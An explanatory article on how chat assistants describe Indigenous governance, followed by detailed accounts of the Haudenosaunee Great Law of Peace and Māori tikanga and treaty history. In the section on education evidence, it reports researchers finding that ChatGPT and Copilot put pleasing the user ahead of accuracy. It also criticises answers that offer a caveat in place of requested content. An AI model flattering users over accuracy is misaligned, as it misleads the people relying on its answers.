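# How language models describe Indigenous governance and buen vivir

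## What does it mean for a language model to describe an Indigenous political tradition?

Language models are computer systems that learn to produce text from very large amounts of existing text. The best known are chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Google's Gemini, Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. Many people now use them as they once used encyclopedias, and some ask how Indigenous peoples govern themselves and what those peoples consider a good society. They may ask about the Haudenosaunee, a confederacy of nations in north-eastern North America whom outsiders often call the Iroquois, or about Māori kin groups in New Zealand, who govern by tikanga, the Māori body of values, law and correct practice. They may also ask about sumak kawsay, which means roughly "full life" in Kichwa, an Indigenous language of Ecuador. The political and constitutional idea of buen vivir, Spanish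 for "living well", grew partly out of sumak kawsay.

Anyone who answers the question "What would a just society look like according to sumak kawsay?" must first decide whose sumak kawsay to describe. The question also brings in "just society", a phrase from European political philosophy. Kichwa organisations, the drafters of Ecuador's 2008 constitution, economists and government planners have given conflicting accounts of sumak kawsay, and they disagree even on whether it is the same thing as buen vivir. A writer can report these disagreements or downplay them. The period matters too, because the phrase came from village life and acquired a different use once it became a constitutional principle.

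It also matters whose voice a model writes in. A journalist for Te Ao Māori News (2023) asked ChatGPT, in Māori, whether it was Māori. It replied in Māori that it was proficient in the language but was not Māori, and that OpenAI had built it in America. Other answers make their origin less clear. In June 2025 the New Zealand research body Royal Society Te Apārangi warned in *Guidelines for the best-practice use of generative artificial intelligence in research* that most tools that write Māori can respond "as if from a te ao Māori perspective" (from within the Māori worldview), while most of them lack the perspectives of particular iwi (tribes). For some Māori, whether a statement counts as knowledge depends partly on the speaker's standing. Shedlock, whom The Spinoff interviewed in 2025, holds that meaning shifts when nobody in the community has vouched for what a learner hears.

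A human encyclopedist also has to decide which account to follow, which period to describe and what voice to use, and readers can hold that person responsible for those decisions. In a language model's reply, these choices result from how developers trained the model and how the user worded the question, rather than from a person making them for that reply.

### How a model arrives at an answer

In pretraining, developers train a model to predict the next fragment of text across an enormous collection. *The algorithmic mirror* (2026) lists literary classics, scientific articles and internet publications among the sources. Anything the model can produce about sumak kawsay at this stage derives from what people have written about it, mostly in widely spoken languages such as English and Spanish. In post-training, developers train the model further on examples of good answers and on people's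 ratings of its output, which shapes its tone, its caution and how readily it declines requests.

The user's prompt also affects the description, because the model calculates which fragments of text are likely to come next from all the text it has been given, including the prompt. A question that mentions "sustainable development" makes the language of development agencies more likely, while one that mentions colonialism favours the language of colonialism's academic critics. Some assistants also search the web first and add the pages they find to the text the model works from. Early versions of ChatGPT could not do this. Karaitiana Taiuru, a Māori ethicist of the Ngāi Tahu iwi, tried an early version and noted in *Māori culture and language observations with ChatGPT* that its replies gave 2021 as the end of its data.

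One model can give quite different answers to what a user would consider the same question. The Ecuadorian researcher Diego Rivas (2026), in *Traducción Epistémica Automatizada*, found that models described sumak kawsay as a rival to development when he asked for an explanation, but proposed ordinary state planning when he asked for policies. *MAKIEval* (2025), which tests the cultural content of models' output, reports that the language of the prompt also plays a crucial role, even when the prompt names no culture. Some researchers consider this desirable. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) defines "cultural localization" as fitting a response to the norms and context that the input language implies, though it concedes that language is a noisy proxy for culture. Language is an especially poor proxy here because a Kichwa or Mohawk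 person may well ask in Spanish or English.

Even the same prompt can produce different answers, because developers usually let the model pick at random among the likely continuations. Mesut Cicek and colleagues at Washington State University gave ChatGPT more than 700 hypotheses from scientific papers and asked ten times whether research had upheld each one. According to the university's *AI gets a D*, the answers were inconsistent, and accuracy was 76.5% in 2024 and 80% in 2025. Answers to an open question about a good society can vary far more than answers to these true-or-false questions, so a single screenshot is weak evidence about a model. A finding is of little use without the model's name, the date and the exact prompt.

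### Who counts as Indigenous

No United Nations body has adopted an official definition of "indigenous", which a UN factsheet attributes to the diversity of the peoples concerned. Indigenous organisations had argued against a formal definition for states to adopt, and the UN Declaration on the Rights of Indigenous Peoples does not include one. It recognises the right of these peoples to determine their own identity.

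The UN system works instead from a list of seven features, which Florida International University reproduces in *Who are Indigenous Peoples?*:

- self-identification as Indigenous, with acceptance by the community
- historical continuity with societies that existed before colonisation or settlement
- a strong link to territories and the natural resources around them
- distinct social, economic or political systems
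- distinct language, culture and beliefs
- a non-dominant position in society
- a resolve to maintain ancestral environments and systems as distinctive peoples

"Distinct" in this list means distinct from the majority population, so two Indigenous peoples need not resemble each other. The factsheet's examples include the Lakota in the United States, the Aymara in Bolivia, the Inuit, the Saami of northern Europe and the Māori, who have no common language, religion or form of government. They are alike largely in that they were there first and others built the state that now surrounds them. The features that mention land and ancestral environments describe a people's tie to a place, but a hasty reader can mistake that tie for a belief common to all Indigenous peoples, or turn it into the stereotype of the born conservationist.

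### Four faults

The most obvious fault in a description is factual error. Taiuru asked an early version of ChatGPT for a Ngāi Tahu pepeha, the formal introduction in which a Māori speaker names their mountain, river and people. It listed Waitaki, a river, among the mountains. When he asked about Tahupōtiki, the iwi's founding ancestor, it found no notable person of that name. It correctly answered his questions about common misconceptions, such as whether Māori were the first people in New Zealand. Human authors make factual errors too. The research-ethics paper *Don't "research fast and break things"* (2022) and the developers' guide *Data Justice in Practice* (2022) both cite Article 1 of Ecuador's constitution for the rights of nature, which Rivas correctly places in Articles 71 to 74.

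Romanticization means describing a people as purer, wiser or more peaceful than the record supports, usually by leaving out conflict, hierarchy and change. For example, an account of the Haudenosaunee would be romanticized if it described how the nations made peace with one another but omitted the wars they later fought with their neighbours. Some institutions deserve praise, and praising them is not romantic unless the writer omits facts that would undercut the praise.

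Homogenization treats distinct peoples as one, with interchangeable beliefs and institutions. Explaining tikanga by saying that Indigenous peoples decide by consensus and regard the land as kin would be an example, because the same sentence could describe the Kichwa just as well. Even writers who know better can do this. *Indigenizing the Drake Equation* (2026), a paper on applying Indigenous methods to the search for life in the galaxy, says that there are Mi'kmaw knowledges and Salish knowledges but no pan-Indigenous ones. The same section then calls nature "sacred and familial" for "many, if not all" Indigenous knowledges. That generalization may be defensible, and comparison is legitimate, but it tells a reader nothing about how any particular people governs itself.

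The last fault is giving a caveat instead of content. Taiuru put several negative stereotypes to ChatGPT, and in one reply it warned him that generalisations about any group, "including Maori women", were neither appropriate nor accurate. He called the warning a welcome surprise, and it was a good reply to a stereotype. But the same warning would not answer a question about how a hapū (a kin group within an iwi) reaches decisions. A useful caveat gives information, such as who disagrees and what they disagree about.

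Only the first of these faults requires a false statement. Consider a short answer composed as an illustration, which no model produced:

> Sumak kawsay is a Kichwa phrase that appears in Ecuador's 2008 constitution. It refers to a tradition that, like many Indigenous traditions, values harmony between people and the natural world. The phrase's meaning varies between communities, and readers can learn more from Kichwa people.

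Every sentence in the answer could pass a fact-check, but the picture is romantic because harmony is the only trait mentioned. The answer omits the long dispute between Indigenous organisations and the Ecuadorian government over what the phrase commits the state to. The middle sentence could be about another people and another document if "Kichwa" and the constitutional reference were replaced. The last sentence mentions variation without describing any. Rivas uses the phrase "La respuesta no miente; traduce" ("The answer does not lie; it translates") to make a similar observation about the real answers he collected.

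Every summary leaves things out, and a three-sentence answer cannot fully explain a constitutional dispute, so an omission alone does not show that a model has described a tradition badly. Omissions matter if they consistently make the description more flattering or more generic, and if they persist when the user asks for a longer answer. Noticing what is missing takes someone who knows the tradition well, so these faults are much harder to measure than a factual error such as naming the wrong river.

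### Three traditions, and the evidence about them

A model has to get different things right for each of the three traditions. The Haudenosaunee have a confederal constitution, the Great Law of Peace, with member nations, council titles and procedures that a description can get right or wrong in detail. Tikanga is living law inside a common-law state. It differs between iwi and between hapū and continues to change, so an answer that treats it as one fixed code is wrong. Sumak kawsay entered Ecuador's constitution, and its Aymara relative, suma qamaña, entered Bolivia's a year later. The risk with these is that a model gives the state's version in place of everyone else's. A model could describe one tradition well and another badly, and a single score for "Indigenous knowledge" would hide the difference.

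Direct evidence is scarce. Rivas appears to have published the only audit of language models' answers about sumak kawsay. In April 2026 he collected 36 answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude on four Ecuadorian topics, and only nine of them respond to questions about sumak kawsay.

Nobody seems to have published a comparable test on tikanga-based governance. Taiuru's trial was informal, used a very early ChatGPT and dealt mainly with language, prayer and genealogy. Royal Society Te Apārangi's statement about missing iwi perspectives is expert guidance, and the guidelines report no experiment behind it. Hudson (2024), in *Whānau identification of mātauranga and tikanga Māori*, a doctoral thesis at Massey University, instead examines which Māori knowledge and tikanga could inform the design of future AI systems. Nobody seems to have published even related work of this kind on Haudenosaunee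 government.

Beyond this small core, a wider group of studies, uneven in quality and relevance, examines how AI systems portray Indigenous and other non-Western peoples. *Documenting Patterns of Exoticism of Marginalized Populations within Text-to-Image Generators* (2025) comes closest to politics. It found that when prompted for people in Parliament, image generators showed Americans seated in chairs and Indigenous Americans gathered around a fire. Models that generate text may behave differently. The same paper cites two 2024 studies of text. Washburn and McCutchen found that ChatGPT's summary of American history played down Indigenous perspectives, and Nyaaba, Zhai and Faison found that OpenAI's GPT-4o missed nuances in Native American views of animals. *Risks of Cultural Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that models can repeat narratives that once served to homogenize non-Western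 cultures, though its evidence comes from only one model and one commercial interface.

Some of the evidence comes from education. Researchers writing in The Point, an Australian outlet, tried ChatGPT and Copilot on Indigenous lesson planning and reported that both put pleasing the user ahead of accuracy. *I Would Never Trust Anything Western* (2025), which records the views of teachers in Hawaiian schools, cites earlier research for the claim that models often misrepresent smaller language communities. In *Indigenous (Mis)Representation in Emerging LLM Research Methodologies*, an undergraduate project at the University of California, Riverside, Hanson and Kugel analysed 52 Western films drawn from Wikipedia and from suggestions by ChatGPT and Gemini. The project provides evidence about the models' film recommendations but little about how a model describes a people in its own words.

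*Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the culture of the Igbo of Nigeria, using material that native speakers had verified. It found a large gap between the models' fluency and their cultural knowledge, and showed that models could answer multiple-choice questions by matching patterns, without understanding the culture. This affects how to read the other studies, because a model that picks the right number of Haudenosaunee nations from four options may still be unable to explain how their council reaches a decision.

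## What is Haudenosaunee government, and what do summaries get wrong?

The Haudenosaunee Confederacy unites the Mohawk, Oneida, Onondaga, Cayuga and Seneca nations and, since the early eighteenth century, the Tuscarora. Its constitution is the Great Law of Peace, or Kayanerenkó:wa in Mohawk. The Haudenosaunee kept the law for centuries in speech, ceremony and wampum (strings and belts of shell beads) before anyone wrote it down. In *Kayanerenkó:wa*, Williams (2019), a lawyer who has represented Indigenous nations for forty years, treats the Great Law as a legal system still in force.

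Short summaries omit most of the Haudenosaunee system of government. World History Commons' *The Constitution of the Iroquois Nations*, a page for teachers, describes the confederacy as the world's oldest living participatory democracy and its constitution as a likely influence on that of the United States. Neither claim covers who sits on the council or how it makes decisions. There is no published test of a language model on the Great Law. The closest study, *Evaluating Machine Perception of Indigeneity* (2023), examines ChatGPT's perceptions of Indigenous roles in general.

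### The founding account

The five nations were killing one another in cycles of revenge when a man known as the Peacemaker (Deganawida or Tekanawita in written versions) arrived with a plan to end the fighting. He won over leaders one at a time. Jigonhsasee, a woman who lived beside the warriors' path, accepted his message early. Hiawatha had lost his family and left Onondaga in grief. The Peacemaker consoled him, and Hiawatha became his spokesman. Tadodaho, an Onondaga leader whom people feared as a sorcerer, held out the longest. The allies marched to him singing, healed his mind and gave him charge of the council fire. In McMaster University's *There has to be truth before there can be reconciliation*, the Mohawk scholar Rick Monture takes that ending to mean that if you can change the worst person, everything else should be easy.

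In a telling that Williams quotes, the Mohawks ask the Peacemaker to explain his three "words". The Good Message means that people respect each other as though they were one person. Power is the strength the nations gain by joining hands. Peace means an end to the killing, so that anyone can travel safely from village to village.

English versions usually translate these principles as peace, power and righteousness, which loses some of their meaning. The word for peace also means health, as the Onondaga faithkeeper Oren Lyons (2010) told an American audience in *Scanno*. The Seneca scholar John Mohawk, whom Williams quotes, warned that "righteousness" has Christian and self-righteous overtones. He also held that the law's founders expected enemies to agree only enough to replace fighting with talking. Summaries that present the Haudenosaunee as naturally harmonious are mistaken, because the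 procedures exist to deal with quarrels.

### Chiefs and clan mothers

The Grand Council has fifty chiefs' titles. The table combines figures Powless gives in *Little Hills and Beautiful Basket*, a children's story on the Onondaga Nation's website, with figures from the Haudenosaunee Confederacy's *Confederacy Structure*.

| Nation | Chiefs | Clan mothers | Place in debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mohawk | 9 | 9 | Older Brothers |
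| Seneca | 8 | 8 | Older Brothers |
| Oneida | 9 | 9 | Younger Brothers |
| Cayuga | 10 | 10 | Younger Brothers |
| Onondaga | 14 | 13 | Firekeepers |

Each title is also a name that passes to the next holder, so the chief who oversees the council is always called Tadodaho. His title has no clan mother, so there is one fewer clan mother than there are chiefs. The Onondaga's fourteen seats give them no voting advantage because each bench must agree on a single answer. Powless's notes are a good source but still need checking. They give the Older and Younger Brothers 18 chiefs each, but his figures by nation add up to 17 and 19.

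Clan membership passes through the mother, and each chief's title belongs to a family of women within a clan. When a chief dies, the clan mother picks a successor. Her nation, its brother nation and finally the whole council must approve him. She also watches his conduct. The fullest written rules for removing a chief are in a text published in 1916 by Arthur C. Parker, archaeologist of the New York State Museum. Murphy put the text online, with his own preface, in *About the Iroquois Constitution*. Under these rules, a failing chief receives three warnings. On the women's orders, the war chief then takes away the deer antlers that mark the office and returns them to the women. In the Haudenosaunee Confederacy's current account, the clan mother gives the warning and removes the antlers herself.

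Women own the titles but only men hold them, so "matriarchy" would be too simple a word for this system. In Parker's text, the men of the clan can also propose a rival candidate, and women who wilfully withhold a title lose it to a sister family.

A chief's death also sets off the condolence ceremony. The council cannot meet for ten days. The other side then comes to the bereaved side, recites the contents of thirteen wampum strings to console it, and helps install the new chief. The Onondaga count as Older Brothers in this ceremony, although they sit apart in debate. The ceremony opens with gestures of wiping the eyes, clearing the throat and unblocking the ears. In a passage that Williams quotes, the Mohawk political scientist Taiaiake Alfred explains that people in pain cannot see, speak or hear properly, so a peacemaker has to deal with their grief first.

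Wampum is both a record and a credential. A messenger carries a string to prove that a summons is genuine, and the Hiawatha Belt represents the five nations as four squares joined to a central heart. *Holding Hands With Wampum* (Muller, 2008) traces council fires and wampum from the Great Law to present-day dealings with the Canadian state.

### How a proposal moves through the Grand Council

In Powless's story the Mohawks report that strangers with "thunder sticks" and large ships have settled along a river. Should the confederacy drive them off or open talks? Under the rules in Parker's text, the question would move like this:

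1. The Mohawks send word to the Onondaga, who decide whether the matter is important enough for a Grand Council. According to Indian Time (2010), a Mohawk newspaper, they sometimes send an issue back for the nation to solve at home.
2. Once the chiefs have assembled, the Onondaga give thanks for the earth, waters, plants and animals, and announce the subject.
3. The nine Mohawk chiefs deliberate in three groups. Two groups discuss the question while the third listens for errors and then confirms the result. The Seneca chiefs consider it next, and the two nations must agree.
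4. The question crosses the fire to the Oneida and Cayuga. They reach a unanimous decision of their own and report it to the Mohawks.
5. The Mohawks put the matter before the Onondaga. If the two sides agree, the Onondaga confirm their decision; if not, the Onondaga decide.
6. The Mohawks announce the outcome to the open council.

The Onondaga have limited power to overrule the others. If they reject a decision both sides agree on, the two sides reconsider, and if they reach the same decision again, the Onondaga must confirm it. According to the Haudenosaunee Confederacy, the Onondaga may object to an agreed plan only if they believe it conflicts with the Great Law. Powless adds that any bench can restart the process for a good reason, and that the council waits overnight before deciding difficult questions.

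The accounts differ on some steps. In Powless's account, the Younger Brothers answer the Mohawks' question before the Older Brothers do, and the council also goes around all three benches once just to agree to hear the Mohawks. In each account, though, the Onondaga take up the question last.

The usual one-word summary, "consensus", leaves out how much discipline this takes. Chiefs confer quietly within their own bench and reply through a speaker, whom nobody may interrupt. The Pluralism Project's *Haudenosaunee Iroquois Religion and Politics* describes another rule of debate, that a representative must repeat what the other side said before responding. Parker's text also requires each Onondaga chief to join the majority "without unwarrantable dissent", so a unanimous decision can include chiefs who at first opposed it. If a danger threatens to ruin the whole confederacy, the chiefs must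 put the decision to the people.

### Which text, and how old?

Much of this detail depends on one written version. Parker's main source was Seth Newhouse, a Mohawk from Six Nations of the Grand River in Ontario. The 117 numbered articles make the law look like a modern constitution. Newhouse's own nation may also have affected the content. His version makes the Mohawk chiefs "the heads and the leaders" of the confederacy and bars any measure they have protested against, whereas the Haudenosaunee Confederacy holds that all chiefs have equal power and authority. Parker calls the chiefs "Lords", but the Onondaga Nation's story translates the same title as "Good Men", which sounds much less like European nobility.

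John Arthur Gibson, a Seneca chief at Grand River, dictated a long version of the Great Law in Onondaga, which Hanni Woodbury published in English in 1992 as *Concerning the League*. It is a narrative in which the rules are given as speeches to particular people at particular moments. Christopher Buck counted 191 occurrences of the formula "Thereupon Tekanawita said". About two dozen full or partial versions exist, and their main events are more alike than their wording.

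The founding date is unsettled. Lyons puts the Peacemaker more than a thousand years ago. In 1997 Barbara Mann and Jerry Fields argued for 1142, because tradition connects the Senecas' acceptance of the law with a solar eclipse, and one darkened their country that August. Astronomers can date an eclipse exactly, but the tradition connecting one to the Senecas' acceptance is less certain. The written mention of the eclipse comes mainly from a book that William Canfield, a newspaper editor, published in 1902 from notes said to record the Seneca leader Cornplanter. Others have favored an eclipse in 1451. Many archaeologists and historians prefer a date between about 1450 and 1600. The confederacy may also have formed over several generations, in which case no single year would be right. A model that gives 1142 as fact leaves out this disagreement.

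### Did it shape the US Constitution?

Donald Grinde and Bruce Johansen made the best-known modern case that the Haudenosaunee confederacy influenced the US Constitution. At a treaty council in Lancaster, Pennsylvania, in 1744, the Onondaga speaker Canassatego advised the colonies to form a union like his own people's. Benjamin Franklin printed the proceedings, and in 1751 he wrote that it would be strange if the Six Nations could sustain a union and the colonies could not. Supporters add that John Rutledge, who chaired the committee that drafted the Constitution, read extracts from Iroquois treaties to its members. In 1988 Congress passed a resolution recognising the confederacy's influence.

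The anthropologist Elisabeth Tooker replied that the two systems have little in common. Haudenosaunee chiefs gained office through descent and selection by women, seats did not follow population, and decisions had to be unanimous. Jack Rakove, a historian at Stanford, pointed to the lack of evidence in records of the constitutional debates and to European precedents for the same institutions. Philip Levy argued that Grinde and Johansen had misused a passage by John Adams, who was describing English government. The drafters also had no English text of the Great Law, because nobody translated it until the nineteenth century.

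Franklin knew of the confederacy and held it up as an example of union. The evidence that the drafters borrowed particular institutions is much weaker, and a vote in Congress two centuries later does not strengthen it. Murphy's preface, which readers of his copy of Parker's text see first, shows how the stronger claim spreads. He had read that the Iroquois constitution began with "We the people" and searched for the sentence. He never found it, but still concluded that the Iroquois had considerable influence.

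Haudenosaunee people also disagree about this. Lyons says his people passed their form of government on to Franklin. Dawn Martin-Hill, a Mohawk anthropologist who spoke alongside Monture at McMaster University, accepts that the Americans took ideas but thinks the comparison "diminishes the Great Law". In her view, the Americans left out female leadership, the opposition to slavery and anything about the land.

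### The seventh generation

Smithsonian Magazine's *On Climate Change* attributes to the Great Law the sentence "In every deliberation we must consider the impact on the seventh generation." That sentence does not appear in Parker's text. In *Seventh Generation Sustainability*, a mocking essay for the National Association of Scholars, Wood looked for it and found the number seven only in the advice that a chief's skin should be seven spans thick. He traced a similar quotation on Wikipedia to the president of Seventh Generation, a company that sells detergent and paper towels.

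Wood suspects a modern myth, but he searched only one version, and even that version contains more support than he allows. A new chief is told that he must always keep in view the coming generations, even those "whose faces are yet beneath the surface of the ground". Under another article, the nations are to legislate together in the interest of future generations. Neither passage specifies a number of generations.

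The number seven comes from living speakers. In *Scanno*, Lyons quotes the Peacemaker telling the chiefs to decide for "the seventh generation coming". In PBS's *Seven Generations* his wording is "the seven generations coming", a small difference one would expect in an oral teaching. The Mohawk columnist Doug George-Kanentiio (2020) calls it a lawful obligation, and John Mohawk included seven generations in his definition of righteousness. Other sayings have a written source outside Parker. For example, *Little Big Man* (2020), an essay on the news site Indianz.com, traces the treaty language about grass growing and rivers flowing to Gibson's version.

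Haudenosaunee leaders attribute this teaching to the Peacemaker, and quoting it as a clause of the 1916 text is inaccurate. Wood's question about whether it predates European contact remains open. Summaries often present the teaching as environmental advice, which fits the ecological stereotype, but Lyons describes it more broadly as a matter of responsible leadership.

### War and captives

The Great Peace applied to those who joined it. In Parker's text, the Five Nations must try to persuade an outside nation at three successive councils. If its chief still refuses at the third, the war chief clubs him to death, and the war continues until the Five Nations win. The defeated nation may keep its internal government, but it gives up its weapons and has no voice in the council.

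Martin-Hill and Monture compare the law with Gandhi's nonviolence. The story of Tadodaho supports the comparison, but the war articles are harder to reconcile with it. A passage that Williams quotes takes a middle position, listing education, public opinion and, "when necessary, military unity" as means of securing peace.

The confederacy did fight large wars. In the mid-seventeenth century its warriors broke up the Wendat (Huron), Neutral and Erie confederacies. The historian George Hunt emphasised competition for furs to sell to Europeans as a cause. War parties also took captives, because disease and fighting had killed so many people at home. Families adopted some captives to replace dead relatives, while others died under torture. Historians disagree about whether some of the survivors were slaves, which complicates Martin-Hill's remark about opposition to slavery. Adoption could be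 absolute, since Parker's rules forbid anyone to mention an adopted person's original nation again.

An answer that covers little besides these wars repeats an old distortion, since French Jesuits portrayed the Haudenosaunee as savages without law or government.

### The confederacy today

The Grand Council still meets at Onondaga, near Syracuse in New York State, and Sid Hill has been Tadodaho since 2002. The Tuscarora raise their concerns through the Cayuga. The confederacy issues its own passports, but in 2010 Britain refused to let the Haudenosaunee lacrosse team use them to enter the country for a world championship.

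After the American Revolution, many Haudenosaunee moved to the Grand River in Ontario and kept a confederacy council there. In 1924 the Canadian government removed that council from power and imposed an elected one. The Cayuga chief Deskaheh had recently gone to Geneva to argue for Six Nations sovereignty before the League of Nations. Monture (2010) discusses his campaign in a chapter that also covers Duncan Campbell Scott, the poet who ran Canada's Department of Indian Affairs. The hereditary chiefs kept meeting, and Grand River still has both councils. In New York, the Seneca Nation has had an elected government since 1848.

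Summaries often describe Haudenosaunee government in the past tense, although it still operates. They also often present the Grand Council as the only government of all Haudenosaunee people, which leaves out a dispute over authority that has lasted a century at Grand River.

### Judging the sources and the answers

Six Nations Polytechnic, an Indigenous college at Grand River, has published guidance on choosing sources. Six Nations Polytechnic's *Authentic Research* came out of a project on whether generative AI could help revive the six Haudenosaunee languages, all of which are in danger of extinction. Its Decolonizing Evaluative Assessment Tool asks researchers, among other things:

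- whose knowledge a source puts at the centre
- whether it uses Indigenous methods or only mentions them
- whether it avoids commodifying sacred practices
- whether its authors are legitimately Indigenous

The college designed the tool for research on AI and language learning, but its questions can also be used to assess a chatbot's sources. Murphy's preface would do poorly on the first question because it values the Great Law largely for what it gave the United States. The tool cannot settle every dispute, because Newhouse, Gibson, Lyons and Martin-Hill all pass the authorship test yet differ on what the law contains or what matters in it.

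An answer to a general question about Haudenosaunee government has room for only some of this. An informed one can be told from a stock one by whether it has:

- the path of a decision between the benches, including what happens when they disagree
- the clan mothers' power to nominate and remove chiefs, with the approvals a nominee needs
- a named version or speaker for every quotation, above all for the seventh generation
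- a range of founding dates, with the eclipse as the argument for 1142
- a distinction between Franklin's admiration for the union and any borrowing in the Constitution
- the seventeenth-century wars, and the hereditary and elected councils that exist now

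## What is Māori governance based on tikanga, and what do summaries get wrong?

Before Europeans arrived, Māori political power lay mainly with hapū, groups descended from a common ancestor and large enough to wage war, host guests and harvest food together. Extended families (whānau) made up a hapū, and related hapū made up an iwi. Māori have no equivalent of the Haudenosaunee Grand Council. Whānau, hapū and iwi all lived by tikanga, which the judge Edward Taihakurei Durie defined as something from which people "can determine the correct action". The Law Commission's *He Poutama* (2023), a long official account of tikanga, starts from his definition. The commission, a public body that works on law reform in New Zealand, asked Māori experts to guide the project.

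The commission avoids translating tikanga as "Māori law". Tikanga has the quality of law, but it also covers ritual, ethics and everyday conduct, and its practice differs between groups more than the word "Māori" suggests. The usual diagram of whānau, hapū and iwi can mislead too. The historian Ranginui Walker objected that such descriptions make the groups look fixed and kinship look like the only tie. Hapū often split and re-formed, and some villages came together for safety or mutual advantage. Larger groupings became more prominent in the nineteenth century, amid war, disease and loss of land. One was the Kīngitanga, a movement that has had a Māori monarch since 1858. Urban Māori communities without common ancestry, such as Te Whānau o Waipareira in West Auckland, have since adopted many of the same values.

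### What each concept does in a decision

Whakapapa, usually translated as genealogy, determines who belongs and who has standing. It gives a person the right to share in tribal land, to use the marae (the group's meeting place) and to be buried in the group's burial ground. Te Riaki Amoamo of the Whakatōhea iwi said in an affidavit that without it a person has "no right to claim, speak for or take care of the whenua", the land. Whakapapa goes back to Rangi, the sky, and Papatūānuku, the earth, so it also makes people relatives of birds, rivers and mountains.

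Mana determines who may act for the group. Dictionaries translate it as power, authority and influence. The Tūhoe leader Tāmati Kruger says these result from fulfilling one's responsibilities. Rangatiratanga is the authority that rangatira (chiefs) exercise for their people. According to the scholar Margaret Mutu, a chief's mana depended on both seniority of descent and the people's confidence, so a well-born chief could still lose it.

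Tapu puts a person, place or object under restriction, either because it deserves protection or because it could cause harm. The translation "sacred" covers only part of this. The psychiatrist Mason Durie compared tapu to public health regulation. Noa is the state in which people can act freely, and much Māori ritual consists of moving safely from tapu to noa. At a formal welcome on a marae, for instance, visitors arrive tapu and cannot eat with their hosts until the ceremony has made them noa.

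Utu determines what response is due. It includes return gifts, though English writers have often translated it as revenge. Hirini Moko Mead, a well-known scholar of tikanga, describes a sequence of take (the cause), utu (the response) and ea (the settled state). He and Pou Temara, another expert, give the example of a dog that bit an elderly woman visiting its owners. The bite drew blood, which is tapu, and upset the mana of both sides. The owners gave her a valuable piece of greenstone. She could have demanded muru, a ritual seizure of their property, but she accepted the stone and the matter was ea. In other evidence quoted by the Law Commission, two experts add that the people wronged decide when the matter is settled, and that the response may need to exceed the loss.

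Kaitiakitanga is the duty to care for a place and its resources, and it goes with having mana there. Caring for a place includes protecting its mauri, or life force.

### A rāhui, and two funerals

On 9 December 2019 the volcano Whakaari, also called White Island, erupted off the Bay of Plenty and killed more than twenty people. Several iwi responded with a rāhui, a temporary prohibition. The deaths had made the sea tapu, and the mana of these iwi on that coast gave them the authority to close it. They first banned all activity on the water, including swimming, then narrowed the ban to fishing and gathering seafood. Mead and Temara report that people widely respected it, although it cost local businesses money over Christmas. A customary rāhui has no force in state law by itself, though the fisheries minister can support one with a temporary closure. To end a rāhui, people with the right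 authority lift the tapu with karakia (ritual prayer), and the place becomes noa again.

Some rāhui are conservation measures, as summaries often describe them, but this one marked deaths. So did a much harsher one in the early nineteenth century, when Mihi-ki-te-kapua, a female Tūhoe leader, closed a shoreline where her son had died. Some people returned while she still considered it tapu, and she raised a war party that killed many of them.

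Disputes also arise over kawa, the procedures that put tikanga into practice. The commission describes a group of elders who were travelling through another hapū's land when one of them died. They left his body at the local marae and promised to return, but the marae's kawa required burial there after three days, and they came back too late. They asked to take at least his nail clippings home. Their hosts were so moved that they broke their own kawa and let them take the body home.

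At another marae, only men could speak. A family arrived to claim a dead relative, and all its speakers were women. The local elder let them speak, and the family was so impressed that it left the body where it was. The hosts put what was tika (right) in the circumstances above the rule. The commission warns that tikanga does not follow precedent as common-law courts do.

Māori scholars disagree about which rules of tikanga predate colonisation. Ani Mikaere, a legal scholar, argues that even the term mana wāhine (the mana of women) arose from colonisation. In her account, everyone had mana until colonists treated it as a male quality, a view that some Māori men enthusiastically adopted.

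### Rank, war and slavery

Traditional Māori society had ranks. People with greater mana were more tapu, and offending them was more dangerous. Slaves, mostly war captives, ranked below the chiefs and ordinary free people, and their owners could put them to work or kill them. Between about 1810 and 1840, muskets made warfare between iwi far deadlier, and many thousands were killed. In 1835 two iwi from Taranaki, Ngāti Mutunga and Ngāti Tama, invaded the Chatham Islands. They killed about 300 of the Moriori, a distinct people who had renounced killing, and enslaved the survivors.

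Conquest was also a recognised basis for claiming land. Kruger lists it alongside discovery, ancestry, gift and exchange. At a Native Land Court hearing in 1893, a witness distinguished people with shares in the whole block from those entitled only to the conquered part. A third group could claim only through aroha, or compassion.

The Tūhoe leaders who once made peace with Te Arawa could not bind other Tūhoe leaders to it. Tūhoe had defeated Te Arawa and carried home the preserved heads of Te Arawa chiefs, and a Te Arawa force came to take revenge. The attackers asked to see the heads, mourned over them and performed a chant of insults so fierce that the defenders came out to admire it. The two sides wept together and made peace, and Tūhoe returned the heads. Then another Tūhoe group, Tamakaimoana, arrived, refused to recognise the peace and set off after the departing Te Arawa force. The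 leaders who had made the peace sent a runner to warn Te Arawa, who ambushed the pursuers. A summary that says "Tūhoe made peace" would be wrong about Tamakaimoana.

### One treaty in two languages

In October 1835, thirty-four northern rangatira (chiefs) signed He Whakaputanga, a declaration of independence that the British Resident, James Busby, had drafted. In the Māori text, sovereign power is "kingitanga" and "mana", and it belongs to the chiefs acting together. "Kawanatanga" is a function of government that only people appointed by the chiefs may exercise.

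The Treaty of Waitangi followed in February 1840. The missionary Henry Williams and his son Edward translated the English draft into Māori overnight. More than 500 rangatira eventually signed, and all but 39 of them signed the Māori text, te Tiriti o Waitangi. Some leaders refused to sign, and others never had the chance.

| Article | Māori text | English text |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The chiefs give the Queen "te kawanatanga katoa", the complete government of their lands | The chiefs cede "all the rights and powers of Sovereignty" |
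| 2 | The Queen confirms "te tino rangatiratanga" over lands, villages and all taonga (treasures) | The Queen guarantees possession of lands, forests, fisheries and other property |
| 3 | The Queen protects Māori and gives them the same "tikanga" (here, rights and duties) as the people of England | The Queen protects Māori and gives them the rights of British subjects |

Kāwanatanga comes from kāwana, a Māori form of "governor" that many readers knew from scripture as Pontius Pilate's title. The historian Ruth Ross pointed out in 1972 that the translators of te Tiriti in 1840 had avoided mana, the word used for sovereign power five years earlier. The Hokianga scholar Patu Hohepa, quoted in the Northland Age, denies that the English version is a translation of te Tiriti.

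The Waitangi Tribunal, a permanent commission of inquiry into Māori claims against the Crown, concluded in *Treaty Signatories Did Not Cede Sovereignty in February 1840* (2014) that the British had intended to acquire sovereignty but had not explained this to the rangatira (chiefs) of the far north. The rangatira had agreed that a governor would control British subjects and keep the peace. As the NZ Herald reported, they had expected to be his equals, with each side having its own sphere and the details to be negotiated later. The finding contradicted earlier Tribunal reports.

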